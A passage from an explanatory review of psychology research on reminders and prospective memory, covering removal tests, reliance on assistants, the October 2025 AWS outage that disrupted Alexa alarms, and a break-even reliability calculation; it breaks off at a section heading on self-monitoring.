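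An alarm's sound signals that the moment has come, so its label should describe the action. "Ring the pharmacy about the repeat prescription" is better than "pharmacy", which could mean collecting something. When an intention depends on an event, such as seeing a colleague who needs a message, a written reminder needs to include the colleague as well as the message, because the user has to recognise the occasion.

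Adding more detail than this may make people more confident without helping them remember. In *Context-Aware Robot Reminders*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Tang (2026) compared plain reminders with ones that also mentioned the situation in which the person had formed the intention. The 21 participants received them from a simulated robot during a cooking game. Those who got the more detailed reminders were more confident of remembering, but they trusted the robot no more and found it no more useful. The result is tentative because the sample was so small, and higher confidence would be a drawback if it led people to ignore later alerts.

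Reminders may work even when people don't write them themselves. In Henry and colleagues' game, players did equally well whether they opened the to-do list themselves or the game showed it to them. This is encouraging for assistants that schedule alerts from what they have read, although their alerts may contain errors, unlike the game's list, which was always correct.

### When it should arrive

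A reminder can also come too early. Vortac and colleagues (1995), whose work Peper and colleagues summarise, had people do a simulated air traffic control task and showed them reminders only before the moment to act, only around that moment, or throughout. The reminders helped only if they were visible when the person had to act.

People can stop noticing a reminder that is always visible. In a 2011 experiment by Loft and others, reminders that stayed on the screen throughout did not improve prospective memory. Peper and colleagues' permanent lists did improve it, as did Vortac's, so the risk of habituation depends on the circumstances. An entry that has sat at the top of a to-do list for three weeks is probably easier to overlook than a list that a student sees for half an hour.

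Guynn and colleagues' result shows that an early reminder can still help if it names both the cue and the action. Such a reminder probably strengthens the link between the two, so that the cue brings the action to mind more easily. But the gap in that study was about a minute. If an assistant says over breakfast that the pharmacy shuts at six, the user still has to remember all through the workday to call. An alert at half past five would be much safer if the user is free to phone then. If the calendar shows a meeting from five until half past six, the alert has to come before five.

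### Outside the laboratory

Few of these experiments kept people waiting for more than a few minutes. In *Remembering What to Do When the Time Comes*, Fellers, Miyatsu and Storm (2021) gave 128 people medical information about dry eye and asked them to contact the experimenter two days later. Participants who set reminders were more likely to do so than those who did not, but they remembered the medical information no better. An assistant that reminds a patient to call the clinic should therefore also show what they meant to ask.

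The measured size of such an effect is less trustworthy if participants chose for themselves whether to set reminders. Those who did may also have been more conscientious or more willing to get in touch, and so would have done better even without reminders.

Reminders are likely to help much less in daily life than in the laboratory, because experimenters choose tasks that people often forget. In a study by Haas and colleagues, students carried out 69% of the intentions they had listed. If perfect reminders had prevented every failure the students blamed on forgetting, the figure would have been 72%. Many of these students probably already used calendars and alarms, so the 3-point gain is better understood as what they could have gained from more reminders. It is also an average over everything they meant to do, and some of the forgotten intentions will have mattered a lot.

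The same problem makes it hard to interpret trials of reminders to take medicine. Patients miss tablets because they forget, but also because of side effects, cost or doubts about whether they need them, and a text message helps only with forgetting. If a trial measures blood pressure, the result also depends on how well the tablets work, so blood pressure may improve only slightly even if patients forget far fewer doses. To find out how well the reminders work, researchers need to count the doses patients take and ask why they missed the others.

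### Whether reminders free memory for other things

If memory has limited room, as in Gilbert's model, handing over one intention should leave more room for the rest. The best-known evidence for this comes from Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, although they studied memory for information, not intentions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, people who saved a file on a computer were better at learning and remembering what they studied next.

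*Working Memory Capacity and the Saving-Enhanced Memory Effect* (Buchli and Storm, 2025) reports three experiments suggesting that people with more working memory benefit more from saving. Ball, Peper and colleagues measured a different benefit, and found that people with less working memory gain more accuracy on the intentions they hand over, since they would have forgotten more of them. These people may then be less able to use the freed capacity for something else.

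Dupont and colleagues tested the idea on intentions that were worth different amounts. Participants preferred to hand over the valuable ones, which improved their memory for those and also for the less valuable ones. In a second experiment, participants handed over only the high-value intentions, and their memory for the low-value ones still improved. The researchers conclude that people use the memory they save to remember the intentions they didn't hand over.

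Other results are less favourable. If reminders freed attention, Peper and colleagues' students should have judged syllables better with reminders, but they did not. In Fellers and colleagues' study, participants who set reminders did not remember more about dry eye. However, Chen and colleagues found in a 2017 experiment, which Peper and colleagues cite, that reminders improved performance on the other task when that task was hard. Counting syllables takes little memory, so the students may have had no use for the freed capacity. The benefit should be easier to find when the rest of a person's work strains memory, as it did for people who had more intentions to remember or another list to learn.

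Dupre and Ball interrupted the word task at intervals to ask students what they were thinking about. In the second half of the experiment, students who had been told that reminders were certain to appear were thinking about the word task about three quarters of the time, compared with about half the time for students without reminders. They also thought much less about the intention. The effect was missing in the first half, before the students had seen the reminders work. This is good evidence that people can stop keeping an intention in mind once they trust the reminder, though students who are thinking about a task don't necessarily do it better.

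Freeing memory this way carries a risk because people don't choose at random what to hand over. In Dupont and colleagues' third experiment, participants remembered the low-value intentions better than the high-value ones after the researchers took away the external store. Suppose someone asks their assistant to remind them to call the pharmacy but relies on memory to look up a recipe. If the assistant fails, they are more likely to remember the recipe. The participants in these experiments knew what they had handed over. When an assistant captures everything automatically, the user may rely on it for the recipe too, and could forget both if it fails.

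## Testing what happens when an expected reminder does not come

If an assistant fails to remind someone to call the pharmacy, that person has only their own memory to fall back on. They may be no worse off than if they had relied on memory from the start, or they may be worse off because they stopped trying to remember the call once they asked for the reminder.

Researchers study missing reminders with a removal test. They give people reminders until people trust them, then withhold an expected one without warning. The trial with the missing reminder is called a catch trial.

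Experimenters can learn different things from a catch trial depending on the comparison they make. Suppose people carry out 90% of their intentions with reminders and 40% when an expected reminder does not come. That drop shows how much the reminder was helping, but not whether trusting it did any harm. To measure harm, experimenters need a comparison group that has never had reminders. If that group carries out 55%, trusting the reminder lowered the others' performance by 15 percentage points.

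Even a comparison with people who never had reminders isn't quite fair, because those people have also had more practice at remembering without them. A better comparison group gets the same reminders for just as long but is told, before learning the next intention, that no reminder will come this time. These people differ from the unwarned ones only in what they expect.

Experimenters can withhold an expected reminder from each person about once, because someone whose reminder has just failed won't trust the next one in the same way. They therefore need many participants, and each participant's score is based on a few observations.

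If the unwarned people do worse, there are two main explanations. They may have learned the intention less well at the start because they expected to see it again, or they may have learned it properly but thought about it less during the delay, which made it less likely to come to mind. The difference matters when a reminder service fails in the middle of the day. Users who hear about the failure then could still start keeping an errand in mind, but it would be too late to learn it better that morning.

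### Learning the intention less well

In *Great Expectations*, Peper and Ball (2025) tested the first explanation in three experiments. Participants had to make a special response to certain target items during four blocks of an ongoing task. The targets were listed at the top of the screen for the first three blocks but not for the fourth. One group was told the list would be missing before learning the targets for the fourth block, while the other group learned them expecting the usual list.

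The researchers measured how much effort people put into learning. In the first and third experiments, they recorded how long participants studied the targets. In the second, they measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. In all three, they also asked participants how hard they had tried.

People who expected a reminder studied the targets for less time and said they had tried less hard. In all three experiments, when the list failed to appear, they responded to fewer targets than people who had been warned they would not have it. Peper and Ball do not report a matching difference in pupil size. The self-reports are weaker evidence than the study times, because people who knew they would have no help may have felt obliged to say they had tried hard.

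The third experiment also varied how much participants had to remember, but this did not change how much expecting a reminder impaired their performance. This is a little surprising, because reminders help more when there is more to remember. The result suggests that people don't learn even a short list properly if they expect to see it again.

Peper and Ball also estimated how much of the difference in remembering came from the difference in effort. Roughly, they compared people who put in similar effort and looked at how much of the gap between the two groups remained. Effort explained only part of the gap. This estimate is less secure than the experiment itself, because the researchers decided who got a warning but not how long each person studied. People who choose to study longer may also remember better for other reasons.

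After three blocks with reminders, the warned group could still learn the fourth set of targets more thoroughly when they knew they had to. So at least some of the harm in this experiment came from what people expected at the time, and a warning alone reduced it. Whether using reminders for longer weakens unaided memory itself is a separate question. PsyPost's *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* describes experiments on it by Craig Fellers and others.

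If these results carry over to assistants, it matters what users believe when they form an intention. Dictating a reminder at least makes someone put the errand into words, but a user who believes their assistant picks up everything they write may make no effort to remember an errand they have just mentioned in a message to their sister. If the assistant missed that one message, they would be more likely to forget the errand, even if it was otherwise working normally. Peper and Ball's participants always knew which items the list would contain, so their experiments can't show how large this effect would be.

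### Thinking about it less during the delay

Setting a reminder may not stop people from thinking about an intention. Unfinished tasks tend to stay on people's minds, as the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik observed in the 1920s. Dupre and Ball also cite a 1998 experiment in which people were quicker to recognise words related to something they still had to do. In 2015 Landsiedel and Gilbert found that reminders reduced activity in brain regions involved in recalling what an intention was, but not in regions associated with thinking about the future.

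Dupre and Ball borrow a distinction from the psychologist Evan Risko and colleagues. People can use a reminder as a duplicate of what they remember, like backing up a file to the cloud while keeping a copy on their computer, or as a substitute for remembering, like moving the file to the cloud to free up space. If the reminder fails, only people who used it as a substitute should do worse than those who never had one.

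In an earlier experiment by Dupre, Peper and Ball, people who were told their reminder was perfectly reliable thought about the intention as often as people without a reminder. But they had used the reminder only once, and may not have had time to learn that they could depend on it. Dupre and Ball therefore ran the word task described earlier in two sessions, with new word pairs in each.

Each session began with four word pairs to learn, such as *dune* and *manor*. Participants then made 201 lexical decisions, knowing that no targets would appear yet. Four times during this wait, the experimenters asked them what they were thinking about. The four targets appeared during a further 162 lexical decisions.

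In the first session, two groups saw the pairs on the screen as reminders when the targets appeared, and a third group had no reminders. Before the second session, the experimenters told one reminder group that the reminders were certain to appear again and the other that there was a 50% chance. The reminders then appeared for only about half of the participants in each of these two groups.

The table shows how often participants were thinking about the intention when interrupted, and how many targets they got right in the second session. The researchers tested second sessions with and without reminders in separate experiments, one after the other, so the table gives the figures for thoughts as the range between the two experiments.

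| What participants expected in the second session | Thinking of the intention, first session | Thinking of the intention, second session | Targets right, reminders shown | Targets right, reminders withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 18–26% | 13–16% | 76% | 15% |
| 50% chance of reminders | 21–23% | 30–32% | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | 28–29% | 36–45% | 24% | 29% |

The scores of 24% and 29% in the group without reminders come from two sets of students tested under the same conditions, since neither set had reminders that could fail to come.

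In the first session, both reminder groups already got about twice as many targets right as the group without reminders, but those who were certain of a reminder thought about the intention reliably less only in the second session. All the interruptions came before anyone could see whether the reminders had appeared, so this difference must come from what people expected.

People thought about the intention somewhat less once they trusted the reminder, but the larger change was in the group without reminders, who thought about it more in the second session than in the first. They may have been trying harder because they had done badly the first time. The gap between the groups is therefore good evidence that reminders affect what people think about, but it exaggerates how much trusting a reminder made people stop thinking about their intentions.

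### How much worse the unwarned did

When the reminders failed to appear, people who had been certain of them got 15% of the targets right, compared with 29% for people who had never had reminders. With four targets each, that is a difference of about half a target per person. Dupre and Ball calculated a Bayes factor of 2.78, meaning that the data were not quite three times as likely if the difference was real as if there was no difference. For thoughts about the intention, the Bayes factor was above 1,000.

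In the abstract of their earlier preprint, Dupre and Ball state without qualification that removing the reminders pushed performance below that of the group without reminders. In the published version they call this result suggestive, which seems right. For example, the group without reminders scored 24% in the other half of the study, and measured against that score the shortfall would have been 9 points instead of 14. Peper and Ball's three experiments are stronger evidence that people do worse when reminders fail unexpectedly than when they are warned.

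When no reminders came, people who had thought there was a 50% chance of them got 21% of the targets right. That was not reliably worse than having no reminders, but it was also not reliably better than the 15% scored by people who had been certain reminders would come, so the experiment can't show that doubt helped. When reminders did come, both groups got about three quarters of the targets right, so doubt did not harm remembering. But the doubtful group spent more of the wait thinking about the intention and less of it thinking about the word task.

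No participant in the experiment had used an unreliable reminder. Both reminder groups had seen the reminders work in the first session, and one group was then told that they might not appear. People usually learn how reliable an assistant is by watching it succeed and fail, which might affect them differently from being told. A separate calculation is needed to find how reliable a reminder must be for using it to be better than never having had one.

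It is also unclear whether people missed the targets because they had thought about them less. The group without reminders thought about the intention more in the second session than in the first, yet got no more targets right. Tiredness or confusion with the earlier pairs may have cancelled out any benefit, but the result doesn't suggest that thinking about an intention does much to preserve it.

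Dupre and Ball's participants also knew what to expect before they learned the pairs. Those who were certain of a reminder may have forgotten the pairs because they had learned them less well, as Peper and Ball's participants did. Dupre and Ball mention two other possibilities, that people used to reading the answer off the screen had no other way of retrieving it ready, and that the surprise of a missing reminder distracted them.

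Telling people about the reminder only after they have learned the intention would help to separate these explanations, because expecting a reminder could not then have made them learn less well. Any shortfall when the reminder failed would have to come from what happened later. If the shortfall disappeared, poorer learning would be the likely cause. Ball and colleagues' comparison of older and younger adults used this order but did not take the reminders away.

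### Lists and pictures

Researchers began asking these questions earlier about memory for information. In the usual experiment, people study a list of words and write each one down. Some expect to have their written list when they are tested, but the experimenters take it away. Dupre and Ball cite Kelly and Risko's 2019 experiments as among the first of this kind, and report that in later ones, people who unexpectedly lost their list remembered fewer words than people who knew from the start that they would not have it.

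Both groups see the same words and write them down, so the difference comes from what people do mentally with the words. Whether people trust the paper or computer also seems to matter. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, provided they think the saving is reliable.

People remember less even when nobody has promised them a reminder. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), students copied arrangements of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so a student could either memorise several pictures or keep switching back to look. For half of the 172 students in the first experiment, the window with the original took two seconds to open. The delay led them to look back less often and rely more on memory.

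The students who could look back freely copied the pictures more efficiently, but they remembered less when everyone had to rebuild the arrangements in a surprise test at the end. In a second experiment with another 172 students, looking back freely harmed memory even when students knew the test was coming.

In the third experiment, some students had to rely on the original as much as possible, and those who also knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss. People can therefore use the aid and still learn if they deliberately try to. But the second experiment shows that they may not try when they are free to choose how they work.

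Meyerhoff's *Cognitive Offloading Impairs Memory Accuracy in an Intention Offloading Task* examined this with a task closer to prospective memory. In an experiment, 384 participants dragged pictures across a screen and had to take some of them to a different place. Some participants had to set reminders for these pictures, and others were not allowed to. Reminders helped people put the pictures in the right place, but people were later worse at recognising the pictures they had set reminders for.

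Announcing the recognition test beforehand made no difference, which fits poorly with Grinschgl and colleagues' third experiment. It is unclear which of the several differences between the two tasks matters. Meyerhoff tested whether people recognised a picture, not whether they remembered what they had meant to do with it. The result therefore shows that handing over an intention can weaken memory for the things involved, but not whether the person would have carried out the intention if the reminder had failed.

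The results for lists probably carry over to the content of an intention, such as whom to call and why. Peper and Ball found the same drop in effort and poorer memory for targets that people had to act on. But in the list experiments, the experimenter asks people to recall the words. Someone whose alarm has failed may never begin to search their memory, and those experiments can't measure that.

Dupre and Ball's experiment has a milder version of the same limitation. When their reminders failed, the top of the screen was blank, so an attentive participant could notice that something was missing. A silent phone looks the same whether an alarm has failed or was never set. Participants also still had to watch for the targets, whereas people who set an alarm don't have to watch for the right moment. Both differences suggest that a failed alarm could do more harm than a failed reminder did in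 the experiment. But people care more about taking their medicine than about targets such as *dune* and *manor*, and they have all day for something else to remind them.

People may at least remember that they handed something over. In a 2011 study by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, people who expected to find information online remembered less of it but were better at remembering where to find it. Dupre and Ball cite this study and suggest that people with reminders may similarly remember that a reminder exists and where it is. Someone who remembers at five o'clock that something was on the list can open it, as long as it is still available.

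### When a real service fails

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, disrupted many online services. The German broadcaster DW reported that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was among them. According to TechSpot's *Massive AWS outage takes down dozens of services including Alexa, Reddit* (2025), users complained on Reddit that Alexa couldn't answer questions and that alarms they had already set were failing.

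Amazon traced the outage to a DNS problem affecting the name of one of its databases. DNS turns the name of an online service into the numerical address computers use to find it. At 1:15 p.m. New York time, Alexa still couldn't turn off people's lights or give them the weather, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite*. Amazon said all its cloud services were working normally again by about 6 p.m.

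For people who relied on those alarms, the failure amounted to a removal test that no researcher had set up. They had set the alarm, had good reason to trust it, and in many cases probably had no warning that it would fail. But nobody compared them with people who had never set an alarm, and the evidence about alarms comes from users' own complaints, so we can't tell how many people missed something they had meant to do, or how many of them would have remembered it if they had never owned the device.

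The outage also made many services fail at the same time, which the experiments leave out. TechSpot's list includes the messaging service Slack and the AI search tool Perplexity. A person who had set an alarm on Alexa and asked a colleague to send a Slack message had two reminders, but both depended on the same company's computers. An alarm clock or a note by the kettle would have been a better second reminder, because it would not have failed for the same reason.

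Some devices may have stayed disconnected long after the outage. On 14 November, more than three weeks after the fault, the speaker manufacturer Sonos warned customers that their speakers might have lost their connection to Alexa and told them how to restore it (*Alexa AWS October 20 Outage*, 2025). Sonos did not close the incident until 5 December. Anyone who had seen on the news that Amazon had fixed the problem could reasonably have assumed that their own speaker was working.

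Most failures are smaller and don't make the news, such as a phone running out of battery or an assistant mistaking "five" for "nine". People can notice an outage from signs such as lights that won't turn off, and this may prompt them to check what else they were relying on. When a single reminder fails and everything else works, the person may have no reason to check.

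## Testing whether unaided memory survives a spell with reminders

People sometimes know that their reminders have stopped, for example because they have cancelled a subscription, changed phones or lost signal for a week. They then have as much reason as anyone to learn an errand properly and watch the clock, so expecting help should no longer impair their memory. But they may still be out of practice. Someone whose assistant has announced a repeat prescription every month for two years has not had to remember it unprompted in all that time.

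Experimenters let people use reminders for a while, then tell them there will be no more and give them the same intention again. They compare these people with others who have done the task for just as long without reminders. Both groups now expect to rely on memory, so any difference in performance should come from how much they practised remembering earlier.

There is some reason to expect that people who have relied on reminders will later remember less unaided than people who practised without them. People who test themselves on material usually remember it longer than people who reread it, which psychologists call the testing effect. *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks*, a doctoral dissertation by Fellers (2024), suggests that noticing a cue unaided may work like a test and responding to a reminder like rereading. But Fellers adds that noticing a cue is more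 like recognising something than recalling it, and the evidence that tests improve recognition is less clear.

### Losing a reminder after ten minutes

Fellers and Benjamin Storm published two experiments on this in 2026 as *Offloading Reduces Prospective Memory Learning*, and the dissertation describes them in more detail. In the first, 108 students did an online word task, such as judging whether baseball is a sport. They also had to follow two rules, such as pressing the space bar for any word with a double letter and for any word with three syllables.

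Every student did the experiment twice, with different words and rules. One time they followed both rules unaided. The other time they had a reminder for one rule that put the words covered by that rule in bold and underlined the relevant letters. Fellers varied which version came first and which rule had the reminder.

The first phase had 160 words, five of them covered by each rule, and probably took about ten minutes. It ended with a catch trial, a word covered by the rule with the reminder that should have been in bold but wasn't. Fellers then told the students that there would be no more reminders, repeated both rules and gave them another 320 words, again with five for each rule.

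Students responded to 93% of the words in bold, but only 10% of them responded on the catch trial. In the second phase, they responded to 24% of the words covered by the rule that had previously had a reminder, compared with 39% when they had followed the rule unaided from the start. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, or about three quarters of a word out of five.

The table shows this experiment and two variations on it.

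| Experiment | Students | With reminder | Catch trial | Second phase, after reminders | Second phase, unaided throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules, one with a reminder | 108 | 93% | 10% | 24% | 39% |
| Four rules, two with reminders | 116 | 96% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Two rules, one with a fuller reminder | 124 | 96% | 15% | 27% | 37% |

With four rules, the later loss was small enough to be due to chance. Fellers suggests that the complicated instructions led students to keep watching for all four kinds of word, which would explain why more of them responded on the catch trial. The loss may also have been small because students without reminders got only 29% right in the second phase. They seem to have gained little from following the rules unaided, so the students with reminders missed out on little.

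The fuller reminder in the third row added "Press Spacebar Now" in large red letters. It comes from the replication, for which Fellers recruited 280 students and analysed 233. The other 109 students saw the original bold type. They scored 93% with the reminder and, in the second phase, 24% after it and 39% unaided. These scores, and those for the other rule in the first phase, match the first experiment's to the percentage point. Two separate samples would hardly ever agree so closely, so these may be largely the same people. The group with the fuller reminder is therefore better evidence that the result holds up. Its loss was 10 points instead of 15, but that difference could easily be chance.

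### What the students had lost

Fellers and Storm attribute the loss to missed practice. Forgetting the rules can't explain it, because Fellers repeated them before the second phase. In a passage quoted by PsyPost, Fellers and Storm write that reminders are "not cognitively neutral".

However, nobody in these experiments visibly improved with practice. Fellers infers its benefit from the difference between two scores that both fell. Students who followed both rules unaided responded to 51% of the words for one rule in the first phase and 35% in the second. Fellers points out that the second phase spread the same number of these words over twice as many trials, which may have made them easier to miss. The students may also have been tired.

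Another possible explanation is that the reminder taught students to look for bold type instead of double letters, and some kept doing so after the bold type was gone. Their memory would then be no worse, and a few unaided attempts might correct the habit. If so, the gap should shrink during the second phase, but five words per rule are too few to show this clearly.

In either case, the loss was fairly specific to the rule that had had a reminder. In the first experiment, students did equally well in the second phase on the rule that had never had a reminder (35%), whether or not the other rule had had one. With the fuller reminder, they did somewhat worse on it (31% compared with 40%), but the contrast between the two kinds of reminder was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that reminders weaken memory in general.

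Students also gained more from the reminder than they lost afterwards. If 51% is a fair estimate of how often they would have responded unaided in the first phase, the reminder raised their response rate by 42 points while it lasted and lowered it by 15 points later. Over the two phases, students responded to about 59% of the words with the reminder and 45% without it. The loss would have cancelled the gain only if they had gone without reminders for nearly three times as long as they had used them and regained none of the skill in that time.

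This calculation covers only the rule that had the reminder. In the first phase, the reminder did not help students with the other rule. They responded to 46% of the words, compared with 51% when neither rule had a reminder. In an earlier experiment with 263 students, a reminder for one rule seems to have hurt performance on the other. Students scored 33% on the rule without the reminder, compared with 49% among those who had two rules and no reminder. The fuller reminder had a similar effect in the replication (41% compared with 59%).

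This conflicts with Dupont and colleagues' finding that people who handed over some intentions remembered the rest better. But Fellers's students had only two simple rules to remember, and their trouble was noticing the words, which may be why the reminder didn't free up any useful mental capacity.

Fellers offers two explanations for the harm. The first is that people tend to miss things they seldom see, and students with a reminder had only half as many words to find for themselves. Consistent with this, students in the 263-person experiment who had only one rule did no better than those who had two. The second is complacency, because students who responded correctly to nearly every bold word may have felt they were doing well overall. In the first experiment, students with a reminder did the word task faster but less accurately. Complacency explains the lower accuracy better than rarity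 does, but the experiments can't separate the two.

### Intentions due at a certain time

Looking for double letters is very different from remembering a call at half past five. The closest experiment on timed intentions is one by Guo and others (2023), which Fellers describes. Participants had to judge whether each item in a series matched the one before, and also to press a key once a minute. A press counted if it came within five seconds of the minute. Everyone could press the space bar to see the time for one second. For one group, a timer also appeared automatically five seconds before each minute ended.

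After 20 minutes of this, both groups had to make five more key presses without the automatic timer. While it had the timer, the reminder group pressed the key on time more often than the other group and checked the clock less. Once the timer was gone, the reminder group was on time less often than the other group, and the two no longer differed significantly in how often they checked the clock.

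So they had gone back to checking the clock, but doing so helped them less. Gan and Guo (2019), in *The Cognitive Mechanism of the Practice Effect of Time-Based Prospective Memory*, suggest why. People who practised 20 timed intentions became better at them than people who practised only the ongoing task, and they also became better at estimating time. Someone who can judge how long a minute lasts can check the clock when the minute is nearly up. People with a timer that appears by itself don't need to develop that skill.

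This probably matters little for the pharmacy call. Someone who is good at judging a minute won't necessarily know when eight hours have passed, and the hard part over a working day is remembering the call at all. The result probably applies best to short waits, such as watching a pan on the stove.

People can lose the benefit of practice only if practice would have helped them, and sometimes it doesn't. Guo, Liu and Huang (2019), in *The Practice Effect on Time-Based Prospective Memory*, found that practice improved performance on timed intentions only when the ongoing task was easy. When they added a 0.6-second pause after each item of a difficult task, practice helped again. People apparently need some spare attention to learn from remembering things unaided. If so, someone who sets an alarm on a busy afternoon loses little of the benefit of practice. Fellers's result with four rules also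 fits this explanation.

The kind of intention may also matter. *Incentives and practice improve prospective memory performance in older adults* describes an experiment in which participants compared pictures and had to respond whenever they saw an animal. With practice they became faster and more accurate at this, but they did not improve at timed intentions. The researchers suggest that people can come to respond to an event almost automatically, whereas nothing happens at a set time to trigger the response. These participants would therefore have lost no benefit of practice by using an alarm for a timed intention. That conflicts with Gan and Guo's result, unless age or task details explain the difference.

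### An experiment that found no loss

Gilbert and colleagues report a contrary result from Scarampi and Gilbert's first experiment. People who had used reminders in the circle task did no worse afterwards without them, at least in the short term. Their summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the experiment could have detected a loss as small as the one Fellers found.

People can also practise different things in the two tasks. In the circle task, the special circles change on every trial, so remembering that number 3 goes to the top doesn't help on the next trial, when number 7 may go to the left. In Fellers's experiments, the rules stayed the same throughout, so students could get better at spotting double letters. Participants in Guo's 2023 experiment likewise judged the same one-minute interval 25 times.

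People also fail at the two tasks for different reasons. In the circle task, people have to handle every circle in order, so they can't overlook number 3, and the hard part is remembering for a few seconds where it goes. Fellers's students knew what to do and failed because they didn't notice the word. It may be easier to improve at noticing something than at holding a number in mind.

A third difference is who makes the reminder. In the circle task, people set their own by dragging a circle, much as they would set an alarm, so they have to think about the intention at least once on each trial. Fellers's students only had to wait for bold type, much as a user can wait for an assistant that picks errands out of messages. Nobody has compared the two kinds of reminder in a single experiment, so it is only a guess that this difference matters.

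If these explanations are right, reminders do the most harm to intentions that recur in the same form. Taking a tablet every evening is more like Fellers's rules, while the call to the pharmacy about a particular prescription is more like the circle task, because the user won't have to remember that call again.

### Whether the loss matters

In a review written before Fellers's experiments, Gilbert and colleagues argue that people worry too much about lasting harm from memory aids. They trace the worry from Socrates to recent claims that Google makes people stupid or that devices cause "digital dementia". They object that people who make these claims predict long-term harm from short-term evidence and ignore evidence that handing things over to aids can also help.

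They add that going without reminders can be harmful. For example, an older adult who believes in "use it or lose it" and refuses reminders forgets far more than necessary now, for a benefit that may never come. Because people tend to stick with the method they are used to, this person may still refuse reminders later, when a failing memory makes them essential.

Fellers's results weaken only part of this argument. They are evidence of a real loss, but the students used a reminder for perhaps ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. PsyPost reports that Fellers and Storm caution that they studied students online over a short period. A loss of 15 points could plausibly grow over two years of reminders, or disappear after a few days without them.

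One piece of evidence suggests that relying on reminders is unlikely to do much general harm to memory. Gilbert and colleagues note that commercial "brain training" has at best a weak effect on general cognitive ability. If hours of practice on memory tasks do so little for memory in general, missing some practice probably does little damage. This is an analogy rather than a test, and disuse might weaken memory even if extra training doesn't strengthen it. But it puts the burden of proof on those who predict a general decline.

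The loss of a specific skill is better established, and how much it matters depends on whether the person will need that skill. A nurse who usually works with an alert system may have to cover a shift when it is down, and so has reason to practise without it occasionally. Someone who can always replace a lost phone within a day has much less reason to practise.

### Longer periods and habits

Some studies have followed people for longer. Fellers cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Tam and others of 12 randomised trials in which patients with high blood pressure received text messages about their medicine, at intervals from daily to every two weeks. Patients who received messages had better blood pressure and reported taking their medicine more regularly. This is good evidence that reminders help over a long period while people receive them. To find out whether reminders leave people less able to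 manage alone, a trial would have to stop the messages, tell the patients they had stopped, and count missed doses over the following months.

*Between Alarms and Scheduling* builds on the experiment by Fellers and colleagues in which participants had to contact the experimenter two days later. Some participants can hand over the action itself by scheduling an email to go out automatically. The researchers reason that these people no longer need to hold on to the intention at all, whereas people with a reminder still have to keep it in mind to some extent. The study aims to find out whether the email goes out and what people remember of a video they watched, so it does not address how well they would manage the next email alone. But software that carries out people's errands gives them even less practice than reminders do, since people still have to act on a reminder.

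People may eventually take daily tablets by habit, which raises the further question of how reminders affect habit formation. A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same circumstances until those circumstances prompt it. A reminder could help by making sure the person repeats the action. But the alarm may itself become the prompt, in which case the habit would end when the alarm does.

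In a 2015 paper on smartphone apps for building habits, Katarzyna Stawarz, Anna Cox and Ann Blandford found signs that relying on reminders helped people repeat a new behaviour but hindered it from becoming a habit. Linking the behaviour to an event already part of the day made it more automatic. This fits the experiment with older adults, who improved at responding to events but not to times.

An assistant could therefore suggest that the user take the tablet when the kettle goes on, and sound an alarm only if the user hasn't recorded a dose by nine. This could work better than a daily alarm at eight because the user would practise responding to the kettle. The evidence suggests this design, but these experiments didn't test it. It would also be more trouble than it is worth for a one-off errand.

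### How reliable a reminder has to be

If people do worse when a reminder they trusted fails than they would have done unaided, an unreliable reminder could be worse than none. Suppose a person acts with probability *S* when the reminder arrives and *F* when it fails, and would act with probability *U* if they had never had one. If the reminder arrives a proportion *r* of the time, the person acts with probability

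*r* × *S* + (1 − *r*) × *F*

The reminder is better than none when this is greater than *U*, which is true when

*r* > (*U* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. In Fellers's first two-phase experiment, *S* is 93% (the words in bold) and *F* is 10% (the catch trial). If *U* is 51%, the score of students with no reminders in the first phase, the reminder has to arrive about 49% of the time to break even.

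That is probably too high, because the catch trial came at the end of the phase, when students were doing worse at everything. On the rule without a reminder, they responded to 56% of the first words but only 29% of the last ones. With 29% as *U*, the break-even falls to about 23%. But this may be too low, because these students had a reminder for their other rule and may have been trying less hard than students with no reminders. Fellers acknowledges that the experiment needed a matching extra trial for students without reminders, which would have given a fairer figure.

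| Experiment and choice of *U* | *S* | *F* | *U* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules, average unaided score | 93% | 10% | 51% | 49% |
| Two rules, last word without a reminder | 93% | 10% | 29% | 23% |
| Four rules, average unaided score | 96% | 22% | 42% | 27% |
| Two rules, fuller reminder, average unaided score | 96% | 15% | 59% | 54% |

All of these figures are low compared with the reliability of a phone alarm, which almost always goes off, but none can safely be applied to daily life. Each value of *F* comes from a single catch trial per student, after a reminder that had worked every time. Few people would trust a reminder as much if it failed half the time. If they kept the errand in mind as a precaution, *F* would rise and the break-even would fall, though Dupre and Ball could not show that people who doubted their reminder did better when it failed.

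The break-even reliability also depends heavily on how likely the person is to remember unaided, which is probably higher for most errands than in these experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would remember to go to the pharmacy 60% of the time unaided, 95% with an alarm and 30% after a trusted alarm fails. They break even if the alarm works about 46% of the time. If the corresponding figures for a parent collecting a child were 98%, 99.9% and 60%, the alarm would have to work about 95% of the time. The better people are at remembering something, the more reliable a reminder has to be before they should stop trying to remember it themselves.

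For an assistant that picks errands out of messages, *r* includes the chance that the software recognises the errand. One that catches 80% of the errands a user mentions would be well worth relying on for a trip to the pharmacy, but not for the school run. The formula also counts every failure as a missing alert, but an alert at the wrong time may leave the user worse off than no alert.

An errand usually allows more chances to remember than a word on a screen does, and anything that prompts the user later in the day would raise *F*. The parent could also set the alarm and keep the time in mind anyway. The break-even reliability would then no longer apply, because a failed alarm would leave the parent no worse off than having no alarm.

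## Measuring changes in how people watch and judge themselves

A parent with a working alarm will collect their child on time whether or not they also keep track of the time, so arriving on time doesn't show whether they still do. To find out how reminders affect self-monitoring, researchers need separate measures of watching for a cue, judging one's memory and noticing a missed goal.

### Watching for the cue

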